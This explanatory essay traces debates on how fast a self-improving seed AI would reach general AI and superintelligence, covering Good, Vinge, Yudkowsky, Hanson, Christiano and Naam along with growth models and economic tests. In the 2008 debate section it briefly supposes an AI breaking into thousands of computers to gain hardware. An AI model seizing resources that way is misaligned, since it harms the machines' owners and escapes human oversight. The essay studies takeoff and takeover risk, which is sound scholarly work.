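# How soon general AI would follow a seed AI, and whether humans would stay recognisably human afterwards

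## Seed AI, takeoff and the two questions

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that can redesign itself. It starts below general human ability, studies how it works, and rewrites itself repeatedly, using the gains from each rewrite in the next. Since the 1990s, writers on the future of AI have argued about how long such a system would take to become a general AI (one that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks), and how much longer to become a superintelligence (one far better than the best humans at nearly all of them). They have also argued, often in the same essays, about whether people living afterwards would still resemble people today.

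People were considering these two questions together before the term "seed AI" existed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Stanislaw Ulam's recollection, published in 1958, of a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. They had discussed accelerating technology, "changes in the mode of human life", and an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The two questions belong together because people would have time to adjust, refuse or choose if the change took a century, but not if it took a week.

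### Good's argument

Most later writing on the speed of the climb starts from a few lines by the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Set out in steps, they run as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
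3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Step 3 is fairly secure. If people built the machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, then it should be able to improve on its own design. (This could fail if people had reached the design by luck, or if it were already close to some ceiling.) Step 4 relies on an unstated premise, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It assumes that the process repeats, with one AI creating a second, which creates a third, each better at AI research than the last. Repetition alone is not enough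 for an explosion. If each new machine added half as much ability as the one before it had added, an endless series of machines would never add more than twice the first gain. And if each round took ten years, even growing gains would take generations to transform anything. Good didn't estimate how the gains would change from one machine to the next or how long each round would take, so the 1965 argument supports the claim that AI would keep improving but gives almost no indication of how fast.

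It also begins with a machine already far above human level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would then produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no derivation for this guess, but it shows how short he thought the step from human to superhuman intelligence would be.

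In his 1965 paper, Good expected the intelligence explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way" and either give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make it redundant, but he did not discuss the effect on people further.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vinge thought Good had captured the runaway but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. In his 1993 essay, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

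Vinge based the "shortly" on an analogy. Natural selection solves problems by trying designs out in the world, while humans run "what if's" in their heads and solve many of the same problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations much faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and humans, and would use their speed, among other things, to create even more capable minds on a still shorter timescale. Asked what happens a month or two, or a day or two, after the event, Vinge answered that there were only analogies to point to, the best being the rise of humankind, but a single earlier transition is weak support for an estimate in days.

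The two questions overlap because three of the four routes to superhuman intelligence in Vinge's essay would make people part of that intelligence. The first route, computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, leaves people out. The others are large networks that wake up together with their users, human-computer interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. On these routes, superhuman intelligence would arrive partly through changes that make some humans no longer ordinary.

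In Vinge's best case, humans would become their own successors. Even this outcome troubled him, because a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, and he wondered how much "fellow-feeling" a vastly larger mind could still have for the person it began as.

### Seed AI, and how the order reversed

The term "seed AI" came out of an argument over Vinge's essay. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on the essay, including one from the philosopher Max More, who accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, set out to answer More by listing the properties of a self-improving program that would affect its path. According to the announcement of 7 September 1998, the list turned into a separate work, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, whose alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs".

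A notice for the second version, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, defines a seed AI as one that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". Understanding is the more important part because, as Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), an AI without a grasp of its own architecture "can only optimize optimizers", whereas one with it can write itself new abilities. He expected progress to stall before that point and then jump. The *Seed AI* entry on the discussion site LessWrong gives much the same account, except that the program improves without human intervention. It starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own code until it reaches human level and perhaps goes beyond it.

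In this picture, a narrow program becomes general by improving itself. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky suggested that better understanding might let people develop a seed AI with fewer resources than previously thought.

Nobody has reached broad AI that way. Companies trained large neural networks, designed by people, on enormous quantities of human writing and other data. The resulting systems could converse, translate and program before they could contribute much to AI research, and they now help to build their successors. Ord's examples of AI's contributions so far include finding better algorithms for training neural networks, designing a more efficient way to multiply matrices, writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. The leading companies increasingly talk of handing more of the work to AI.

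Good's sketch in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) fits this order of events better than Yudkowsky's picture does. In it, people build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then a "baby Newton". They then educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it for a better design, so the machine takes over the work of improvement only after people have brought it to human level.

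This reversal has broadened the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". In older usage, the term refers to a program that edits itself, as in the title of Yampolskiy (2015), *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Ord applies it to any case in which AI contributes to better AI, which then contributes more. The AI may rewrite its own files or build a new system, humans may do nearly all of the work or none, and the gains may explode or fizzle out. This broader definition fits what companies do. By that definition, though, recursive self-improvement alone is not evidence that an explosion is near.

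The writer Tim Tyler says in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* that the seed is, in practice, an existing company, including both its people and its machines. Companies were improving themselves with computers' help long before anyone had a general AI. A company doesn't become a seed on a particular day, so there is no natural date from which to measure how soon general AI follows.

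### Three intervals, and when the clock starts

Estimates of "how fast" often differ because they measure different stretches of the road.

| Interval | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed AI to general AI | AI begins to contribute to its own improvement | AI matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks |
| General AI to superintelligence | AI matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks | AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all of them |
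| Superintelligence to a transformed world | AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks | Science, the economy and ordinary life have changed on a large scale |

"Takeoff" means the middle row. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, a soft one years or decades.

More's 1998 comments, as Vinge quotes them, already separated the last two rows. One assumption is that superintelligence follows human-level AI "quickly and almost automatically", and the other is that once superintelligence exists, everything changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks. A person can hold either without the other. An editor's note printed after Good's 1962 chapter gives a reason the second could fail even if the first held, which is that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway.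 A hard takeoff could then lead into decades of slow change. Vinge expected the transition to be very fast but hoped for a slow one, which he wrote "would be ever so much safer".

In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the same discussion, Vinge also ranked the outcomes by likelihood. He put a very hard takeoff first, arising from computing spread finely across many devices. He put no singularity at all second, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. He ranked gentler paths below both.

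The choice of starting point can affect estimates of the time from seed AI to general AI more than any other disagreement. Suppose general AI arrives in 2030 by some agreed test. The interval is 34 years if it starts in 1996, the year Tyler gives for Google's formation, and 14 years if it starts in 2016, with the work on training algorithms that is the earliest of Ord's examples. If it starts only when AI can carry out all AI research without human help, the interval may be close to zero, because a system able to do that may already be general.

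Dating the start of takeoff later can also remove an objection. The engineer J. Storrs Hall argued that the first human-level machines would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than AI researchers, so progress would not suddenly speed up. Tyler replies that enthusiasts might class that whole period as before takeoff. This keeps the claim of a fast takeoff defensible but makes it less informative about how long people would have to wait.

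The end of each interval is also poorly defined. Tyler doubts that "human-level" intelligence refers to anything, since machines have overtaken people one field at a time, including in chess and in factoring large numbers. Superintelligence is ambiguous as well. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind, and asked whether a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would produce any human insight. Someone who counts the weak form as superintelligence will date its arrival much earlier than someone who requires the strong form.

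A forecast date does not settle any of this. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, drawing on estimates of the brain's processing power, the growth of computer hardware and ways of creating the software. A person could accept that date and still expect either a hard or a soft takeoff.

### Three meanings of "the singularity"

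The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, complained that "the singularity" covered at least three distinct ideas. He called them Verticality (extremely fast change), Superintelligence, and Unpredictability (the claim that nobody can predict what the world will be like afterwards). Vinge seemed to believe all three, though none of them guarantees the others.

Very fast change could come without superintelligence. Bostrom's example was mature nanotechnology, machinery that assembles goods molecule by molecule. It would make progress very rapid by present standards, although human designers would still face huge problems in using it. Vinge agreed, and expected such progress to level off. Superintelligence could also arrive through a soft takeoff and change the world gradually; Vinge described Verticality as only "a plausible side effect" of creating it. Unpredictability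 does not require superintelligence or a sudden jump either. Von Neumann spoke of a point past which human affairs could not continue as before, and Vinge thought he was referring to ordinary technological progress.

The word "singularity" also causes confusion because mathematicians use it for the point where a growth curve becomes infinite. Vinge said in 1998 that he did not mean this, and said so again in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he uses the word for a place where some regularity is lost. Ord's models do contain such curves, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will follow one all the way up. A mathematical singularity is a sign that the model stops applying before the curve becomes infinite, and the historical event could happen without one.

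Of Bostrom's three ideas, Unpredictability matters most for the question about people. If nothing about the later world could be known, there would be no basis for arguing about it, and Bostrom added that trying to steer toward a good outcome would be pointless. But he thought some things were predictable. A superintelligence with the values its makers intended would shape the world to fit those values, so knowing them would reveal a good deal about the result. Vinge kept an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but conceded that a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible. Anyone who argues that people will, or will not, stay recognisably human assumes, as Bostrom did, that some things about the later world can be predicted.

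## The case for a sudden jump past human level

Max More doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised, and in 1998 he answered it with a model of how a seed AI would improve. Progress in the model alternates between stalls and short bursts, and one burst takes the AI from below human ability to far above it.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

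The model has three quantities. Power is the computing power the AI can use. Efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power, which depends on how good its software is. Intelligence is what power and efficiency produce together. Yudkowsky gave no units for any of them and described how they interact only in words, as a loop:

1. The AI uses its intelligence to improve its own code.
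2. The better code raises its efficiency.
3. With power unchanged, higher efficiency gives it more intelligence.
4. It uses the extra intelligence to improve the code again.

The computing power available to the AI hardly changes in the early rounds of self-improvement. It is limited, even if the AI can use the whole internet, and that limit rises only over months as manufacturers make better chips. Computing power rises sharply only once the AI is intelligent enough to improve the hardware.

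Whether a seed AI keeps improving itself depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence produces. If these efficiency gains shrink, the AI stalls, or "bottlenecks". It may get past a stall by running much wider and deeper searches at a tenth of the speed, as if it had ten times the power, but this may not help if the fault lies deep in its design. If each gain in intelligence adds enough efficiency to produce another at least as large, the process sustains itself, and the AI has reached what Yudkowsky called the "Transcend Point". He left open whether the growth would then go on forever, become infinite in a finite time, or stop at some level unimaginably far above human intelligence.

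### What a small change in the return does

Suppose that the first improvement adds one unit of ability, and that each gain lets the AI make a further gain k times as large. The total after many rounds is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, this sum approaches 1/(1 − k) and never passes it. With k = 0.9, the gains are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and their total stays below ten units however long the AI keeps going. With k = 1.1, the gains are 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and so on, and their total grows without limit.

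| k | Total after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 64.5 | 170 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | 137,796 | none |

Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the ceiling ten times higher, and raising it slightly more, to 1.01, removes the ceiling. But systems with k = 0.99 and k = 1.01 look almost the same for the first ten rounds, so anyone who measured only those rounds would have trouble telling which one would level off.

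Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought a pile of uranium and graphite to a k of 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth continues while k is above 1, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes.

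Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence about AI. Fermi knew enough about uranium to calculate which layer of bricks would make the pile self-sustaining, but nobody knows enough about minds to make the same calculation for a self-improving program. The sum also holds k fixed, whereas in the 1998 model the return changes as the AI improves. An AI could start with k at 1.1, use up the easy improvements, and stall when k fell to 0.9.

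### Where the climb would stall

Yudkowsky expected the main stall to come when the AI had to understand its own architecture, meaning how its parts divide up the work of thinking. Until then it could only make its existing parts run better, and those gains would run out. He guessed that the AI would not stall again after that, though he attached "no great force" to the guess.

Yudkowsky thought a machine with human abilities would be far better than any human at programming, so he did not expect another stall at human level. He illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If the two were one mind, Kasparov could wonder about a move and, a fraction of a second later, have checked a million possibilities. Yudkowsky thought the same combination would help with programming. People have a visual cortex that lets them grasp shapes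 without effort, but they have nothing similar for code. An AI could have a "codic cortex" and perceive programs directly.

If so, only some human abilities, combined with machine speed, would be enough for the AI to improve itself as well as humans could. This is why Yudkowsky thought the jump would begin below human level and pass it rapidly. He expected the jump to halt only when the AI was intelligent enough to build advanced hardware for itself quickly.

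He allowed that a seed AI could get stuck near human level in one way, by running short of computing power. If the first seed AI is so wasteful that it needs a hundred times the power of a human brain, then once it learns to use that power as well as a brain does, it can match its old intelligence with 1% of the machine and use the rest for further growth. But if its programmers are so skilful that it reaches human-equivalent ability on a tenth of a brain's power, and it has no other computers to expand onto, it might stay at that level for years, while computing power doubled two or three times, before it moved past it. "I think ten years is the upper limit," he wrote. He gave no calculation for this. If available computing power doubled every eighteen months, it would grow about a hundredfold in ten years, so the limit holds only if that increase is enough.

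The claim about programming has held up worst. Language models learned to program from human-written code and use the same languages and tools as people. They have no special sense for code, and their programming improved alongside their other abilities. This weakens Yudkowsky's reason for expecting the jump to start below human level, but doesn't rule out a jump at or above that level.

### More's objection and the human bottleneck

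More asked why human-level AIs should be able to produce a smarter kind of mind when human cognitive scientists, with the same level of intelligence, had not. He agreed that speeding up a human-level AI would probably be easy, but argued that the faster AI would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that speed would make little difference without better ideas about what intelligence is. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

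Yudkowsky strengthened the objection before replying to it. He observed that all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence. This could be a coincidence, or it could mark a universal bottleneck where any growing intelligence gets stuck. Someone guessing where AIs would stop "could do worse" than to guess the level at which every other thinking being had stopped.

Yudkowsky replied that brains do not rewire themselves. Genes fix the plan for wiring the brain as it grows, and the finished brain, however clever, cannot change that plan. Human intelligence has therefore never had the chance to improve its own design, so its level is a poor guide to where a system with that chance would stop. His other explanation for why brains stopped growing was that the benefit of extra neurons no longer justified the food they needed.

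This is a good answer to the bottleneck argument, but it leaves More's original question unanswered. Human researchers can't rewire their own brains, but they can study intelligence and try to build better minds, and they have found it very hard. To explain why an AI of equal ability would find it easy, Yudkowsky had to rely on the machine's other advantages, especially its supposed talent for programming. He also claimed that human intelligence is easy to enhance by giving more neurons to one mental ability, but he said his evidence was something he had personally witnessed and could not readily prove. He conceded several times that More could be right.

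Hanson pressed Yudkowsky to say what his forecast was based on, if not comparisons with other cases of growing intelligence. In a message of 8 September 1998, Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the system and was explaining how he thought it would work. He predicted "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only where people intervened or added computing power. Most of what happened next fell under that exception, since people kept intervening and adding computing power. Decades of fairly steady progress therefore do not refute his prediction, but the prediction gave no reason to expect that human intervention and added computing power would lead as far as they have.

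### What EURISKO showed

The one real program Yudkowsky could point to in 1998 was EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Its central insight, Yudkowsky wrote to Hanson on 10 September 1998, was that heuristics that apply to any subject can also apply to heuristics, and so improve themselves. For example, a rule for trying narrower versions of anything that half works could produce narrower versions of half-working rules.

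EURISKO did not take off. Yudkowsky thought this was because it could not program new domains, so it could not work in subjects that Lenat, its author, had not prepared. He took this as a precedent for an AI stalling when it needs to create new abilities. But Hanson pointed out that Lenat had drawn a different lesson, which was that researchers had already found most of the big insights and further progress depended on collecting a huge number of small pieces of knowledge. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

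EURISKO improved for a while and then stopped, which fits either explanation. It does show that a program's ability to change its own rules is not enough for an explosion. Cyc's failures count against Lenat's remedy, but EURISKO may still have had too little knowledge. The later success of systems trained on human writing supports Lenat's view that knowledge was a large part of what was missing.

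### Humans and chimpanzees

When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the subject again in 2008, Yudkowsky had changed the model in two ways. He now expected the largest jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, which he thought would happen at or near human level, not below it. He also gave more weight to sudden gains in computing power. An AI that needed another fifty years to finish its planned improvements might rent, or break into, thousands of other computers. Each improvement to its code would then run on far more hardware and have a larger effect, which could raise k from below 1 to above 1.

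He also argued that a gentle takeoff would be a strange coincidence. Once an AI's gains feed back into its own improvement, he thought, they should either dwindle or accelerate rapidly, and only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would keep the pace slow enough for humans to follow. But this assumes that each round of improvement is short. If k is 1.1 and each round takes a year, progress is slow for a long time without any fine tuning.

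Yudkowsky's other main argument came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA, and their brains have the same major parts. The human brain is three or four times as large and somewhat differently wired. These changes were small enough for evolution to make gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. If modest changes to a brain can add so much ability, modest changes to an AI might too. In 2008 he called this only a light suggestion of a threshold, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for many complex changes to build up.

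In 2013, Yudkowsky used the evolutionary evidence more precisely. He set out three possibilities: an "intelligence fizzle" with k below 1, an "intelligence combustion" with k barely above 1, and an "intelligence explosion" with k well above 1 and short rounds. The argument for a fizzle is that, on many computing tasks, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing as the one before. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself then gets back only about log(w). If it puts in a million units, it gets back about 14 (using natural logarithms). Adding those 14 to the original million raises the next return by only about 0.00001, so the process ends almost immediately.

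Yudkowsky concluded from human evolution that gains in intelligence had not required exponential increases in computing power. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The growth of the brain also supports his conclusion. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation allowed it to do the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work and used less energy. But our ancestors' brains grew as their design improved, which suggests that better designs made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

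He then added self-improvement to the argument. Natural selection had applied fairly steady pressure to brains from outside, and they had improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. A seed AI would improve itself, so every gain would increase its ability to make further gains. He expected such a mind either to stall without outside help or to undergo an intelligence explosion, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

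### How far the evolutionary comparison reaches

Evolution provides its strongest evidence against the possibility that a seed AI's self-improvement would fizzle out. Even a process as clumsy as evolution produced large improvements in intelligence, up to the human level, without needing impossible amounts of resources. It provides much weaker evidence about speed, since the gap between humans and chimpanzees took millions of years to open.

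The argument that AI self-improvement would not fizzle out has weak points, several of which Yudkowsky raises himself. The pressure on human ancestors to become more intelligent probably increased over time, so steady gains could hide diminishing returns. He thinks a fuller analysis still leads to roughly the same conclusion. There is also a selection effect, because planets where evolution got stuck before producing intelligent life have no observers. The difficulty of improving a brain by mutation is almost certainly different from the difficulty of improving an AI by engineering.

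A more damaging possibility is that humans pulled ahead through a one-time gain. Hanson attributes their lead to a new ability to accumulate knowledge and pass it on. If that was the threshold, an AI trained on human writing has already passed it and cannot get the same boost again. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares partly agree. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they write that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start. But they think there may be others. For example, better long-term memory might make existing abilities far more useful, or several abilities might each have to become good enough before they work well together.

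Evolution and AI development also reward different things, which weakens the comparison. Chimpanzees' ancestors did not leave more offspring by being slightly better at engineering or science, so evolution did little to develop those skills in small steps. AI companies have a reason to improve them gradually, since customers pay for partial ability. Human success may therefore look sudden partly because skills that evolution had never directly favoured became useful all at once. AI developers who work on those skills from the start might see a smoother rise.

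In his 1998 reply to More, Yudkowsky said that nobody could draw conclusions about a seed AI from the brain. He draws one in his later argument, so the two positions are in some tension. They are compatible if evolution is evidence only about how hard it is to find better designs for minds, and not about how a mind behaves when it improves itself. But then evolution supports only half of the case for a sudden jump, and there is still no example to support the half about self-improvement.

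### Whether the AI still has to rewrite itself

In the 2022 essay *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger say that a seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's leading guess before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, began to succeed. In 2003 nothing in AI worked very well, and it was reasonable to think that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who did understand it could write a small, clean program and let it take over the work. Instead, researchers found ways to train capable systems without much understanding of how those systems think. In January 2015, Soares put the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to general AI at only 10–40%.

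Soares and Bensinger maintain that the central claim was always that a sufficiently intelligent AI would rapidly leave humans far behind, not that a seed AI would come first. They describe self-improvement as one argument for that claim. A commenter on the essay disputes this history, pointing out that Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, had intended to build a seed AI itself. The objection is fair because, although the general claim does not require a seed AI, the original plan and the detailed forecast of 1998 both depended on one.

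Soares and Bensinger cite AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind that learned board games by playing against itself, as evidence that AI can quickly surpass people without rewriting itself. AlphaZero does show that human skill is not a natural limit. But board games have fixed rules and a clear result at the end of every game, whereas AI research often requires expensive experiments with ambiguous results.

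By 2025, Yudkowsky's version of the view no longer required an AI to rewrite itself. When Yudkowsky and Soares ask in their supplement whether AI will cross critical thresholds and take off, they answer "Probably". They think it "decently likely" that an AI will learn to improve itself recursively and become superintelligent with unprecedented speed. But their argument that superintelligence would be fatal to humanity doesn't require this, because they think steady improvement past human ability would end the same way.

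The reinvestment sum also applies when each model trains a successor from scratch instead of rewriting itself, and k can still be above 1. If one model finds better training methods, its more capable successor can find still better ones. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a sharp break is harder to apply to trained models. He thought the break would come when a program understood its own architecture. But much of what a trained model can do depends on billions of numbers that neither the model nor its makers can read like ordinary code, and it can help design a successor without understanding them. Soares and Bensinger allow that the first general AI may be too complicated to improve itself before it has transformed the world.

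People who agree that AI is contributing to its own development still disagree about whether a jump will follow. According to Der Spiegel (2026), the AI company Anthropic wrote that recursively self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

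The threshold view is hard to test in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where the thresholds are, and that the missing piece might be a model three or four times larger or a new architecture and a decade of research. They also report that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and this 1,200-fold increase amounts to about five fourfold enlargements. The models improved greatly, but no single enlargement produced a gap in ability like the one between the two species. This counts against the idea that size alone will produce the jump, though adjustable numbers are only a rough counterpart to brain volume, and the models so far may simply be too small to have reached a threshold.

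## The case for gradual, widely shared progress

Hanson's first argument against a sudden jump, made in September 1998, was a reply to Vinge. He tried to restate Vinge's expectation of very rapid change as a claim he could test against data. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. Hanson saw two problems with this if economic growth is a fair measure of progress. Growth rates rose greatly over the hundred thousand years that ended about a century ago, though human brains ran no faster. Over the following century, computers became vastly faster, but growth rates hardly rose.

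Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list, answered that computers might have been too small a share of the world's thinking power to make a difference. If their total power kept growing at the same rate, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades, and the world's problem-solving ability might then grow with it. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and worked out that an economy growing as fast as its computers would double about every two years. That is far faster than the world economy has ever grown, but much slower than a transformation within days.

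Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that nobody could extrapolate from this record to an AI that could redesign itself, because people had always done the research, at human speed and with brains that could not redesign themselves. Hanson replied that people can describe almost anything new as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, depending on which features they pick out. He added that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up further ways to grow, and asked how different growth through self-improving AI would be.

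Hanson's two facts are good evidence against the claim he attributed to Vinge. They show that growth can accelerate without faster processors, and that faster processors need not accelerate it while people do the rest of the work. They are much weaker evidence about machines that do all of the research. But Yudkowsky's reply also leaves him with no record from which to estimate the speed.

### Many small insights

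When the two debated again in 2008, Hanson focused on where ability comes from. He had argued in 1998 that AI needed "lots of little insights which require years of reading and experience to accumulate". One list member asked what would happen if machines found those insights at an astronomical rate. Hanson answered that he would first need a reason to expect such a large increase.

In the later debate, Hanson applied the same idea to whole economies. A company buys most of what it uses from other companies, which keep improving what they sell. An AI project that tried to make everything for itself would lose the benefit of those improvements. It would do better to trade, and trade would spread its gains to everyone else. Hanson therefore expected many AI projects to advance together, with none getting far ahead of the rest of the world.

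His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in California developed the computer mouse, linked documents and on-screen editing in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its own tools to build better ones. The tools eventually changed office work everywhere, but the laboratory did not advance much faster than the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was "insufficiently recursive". Better editing sped up only a small part of the researchers' work, and the same human brains still did the hard thinking, so k in the reinvestment sum was far below 1.

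He also doubted that AIs could trade improvements as easily as companies trade goods. A better memory system for one AI might not fit another with a different design, and a project whose AI was improving within days would have little reason to wait for suppliers. But Hanson thought that developers would agree on standards so that they could share parts, as other industries do.

Companies have since built their leading models on similar basic designs, and researchers carry methods from one company to another, which supports Hanson's view. But the benefits of building AI have not spread as widely as he expected. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in March 2026 that two or perhaps three companies were consolidating into an oligopoly, with access to the best models and the resources to build the next ones. The cost of training could cause that concentration without runaway self-improvement.

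Hanson's scenario is gradual in the sense that many people share in the growth, but the growth itself is fast. He estimated that the economy had doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Another shift of that size would make the economy double in weeks. He thought the most likely cause was emulations of human brains. So he and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether one project could keep the gains to itself than about whether change could be very fast.

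### Christiano's test

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a measurable definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must be complete first because otherwise any one-year doubling would qualify, since the four years ending with it also contain a doubling.

"Slow" is a misleading name for this. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year.

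| Time for output to double | Growth per year | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 years | 3% | 1.3 |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4 |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 |

China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, doubling roughly every seven years. Christiano's slow takeoff requires the whole world's economy to grow almost twice as fast, and then to speed up further. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, output would double in four years, then two, then one, and would be eight times as large after seven years.

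Christiano argued that AI powerful enough to double output in a year would have slightly weaker predecessors. These would already be worth a great deal of money, and many companies would compete to build and use them. He expected the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to be years rather than months or decades. On this view, weaker systems change the world first, so for any given date of superintelligence, the upheaval starts earlier than it would in Yudkowsky's picture.

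Yudkowsky disputed this in written exchanges with Christiano in 2021. He thought AI might cross a threshold so abruptly that its weaker predecessors would have little time to matter. He also doubted that they would raise output much even with enough time, because regulation would keep them out of large parts of the economy, such as housing and medicine. Growth could then look ordinary until shortly before superintelligence.

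Regulation is a problem for Christiano's test even if he is right about the technology. AI could improve in small steps over fifteen years while laws and habits kept it from affecting output. If it then overcame those barriers all at once, the takeoff would count as fast under the test. World output depends on both what AI can do and how much people use it, so the test cannot distinguish a jump in ability from a delay in adoption.

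### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Economists have since tried to model AI research directly. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, described a paper they wrote with seven colleagues. They used a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research to examine whether the rapid progress of the past five years is likely to accelerate.

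The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks AI self-improvement probably will not run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) says the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his threshold works like k = 1 in the reinvestment sum, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Every unit of progress from outside would then lead to 1.11 to 1.25 units in total, and self-improvement would add a useful boost that soon faded. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

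Naam draws part of his evidence from OpenAI's records of its own research. His follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If experiments rise as a fixed power of tokens, that power is about 0.1. Ten times the tokens would then yield about 25% more experiments, and doubling the experiments would take about 1,200 times the tokens.

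That is a very steep diminishing return, but it is based on only two data points. Researchers may also have used many of the extra tokens for work that wouldn't lead to experiments. A shortage of chips could have limited the number of experiments, however useful the AI was. And a count of experiments doesn't show whether AI helped researchers choose better ones.

Naam also found that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding test scores would suggest. He notes that Anthropic describes more powerful AI as key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If each advance is harder than the last, the pace might only hold steady even if AI does a growing share of the research.

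One part of this case has since weakened. Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, but in November METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, according to the economics writer Noah Smith. Acceleration does not rule out diminishing returns, however. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated while each unit of progress required more research spending. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Progress can still accelerate as long as spending rises faster than the difficulty.

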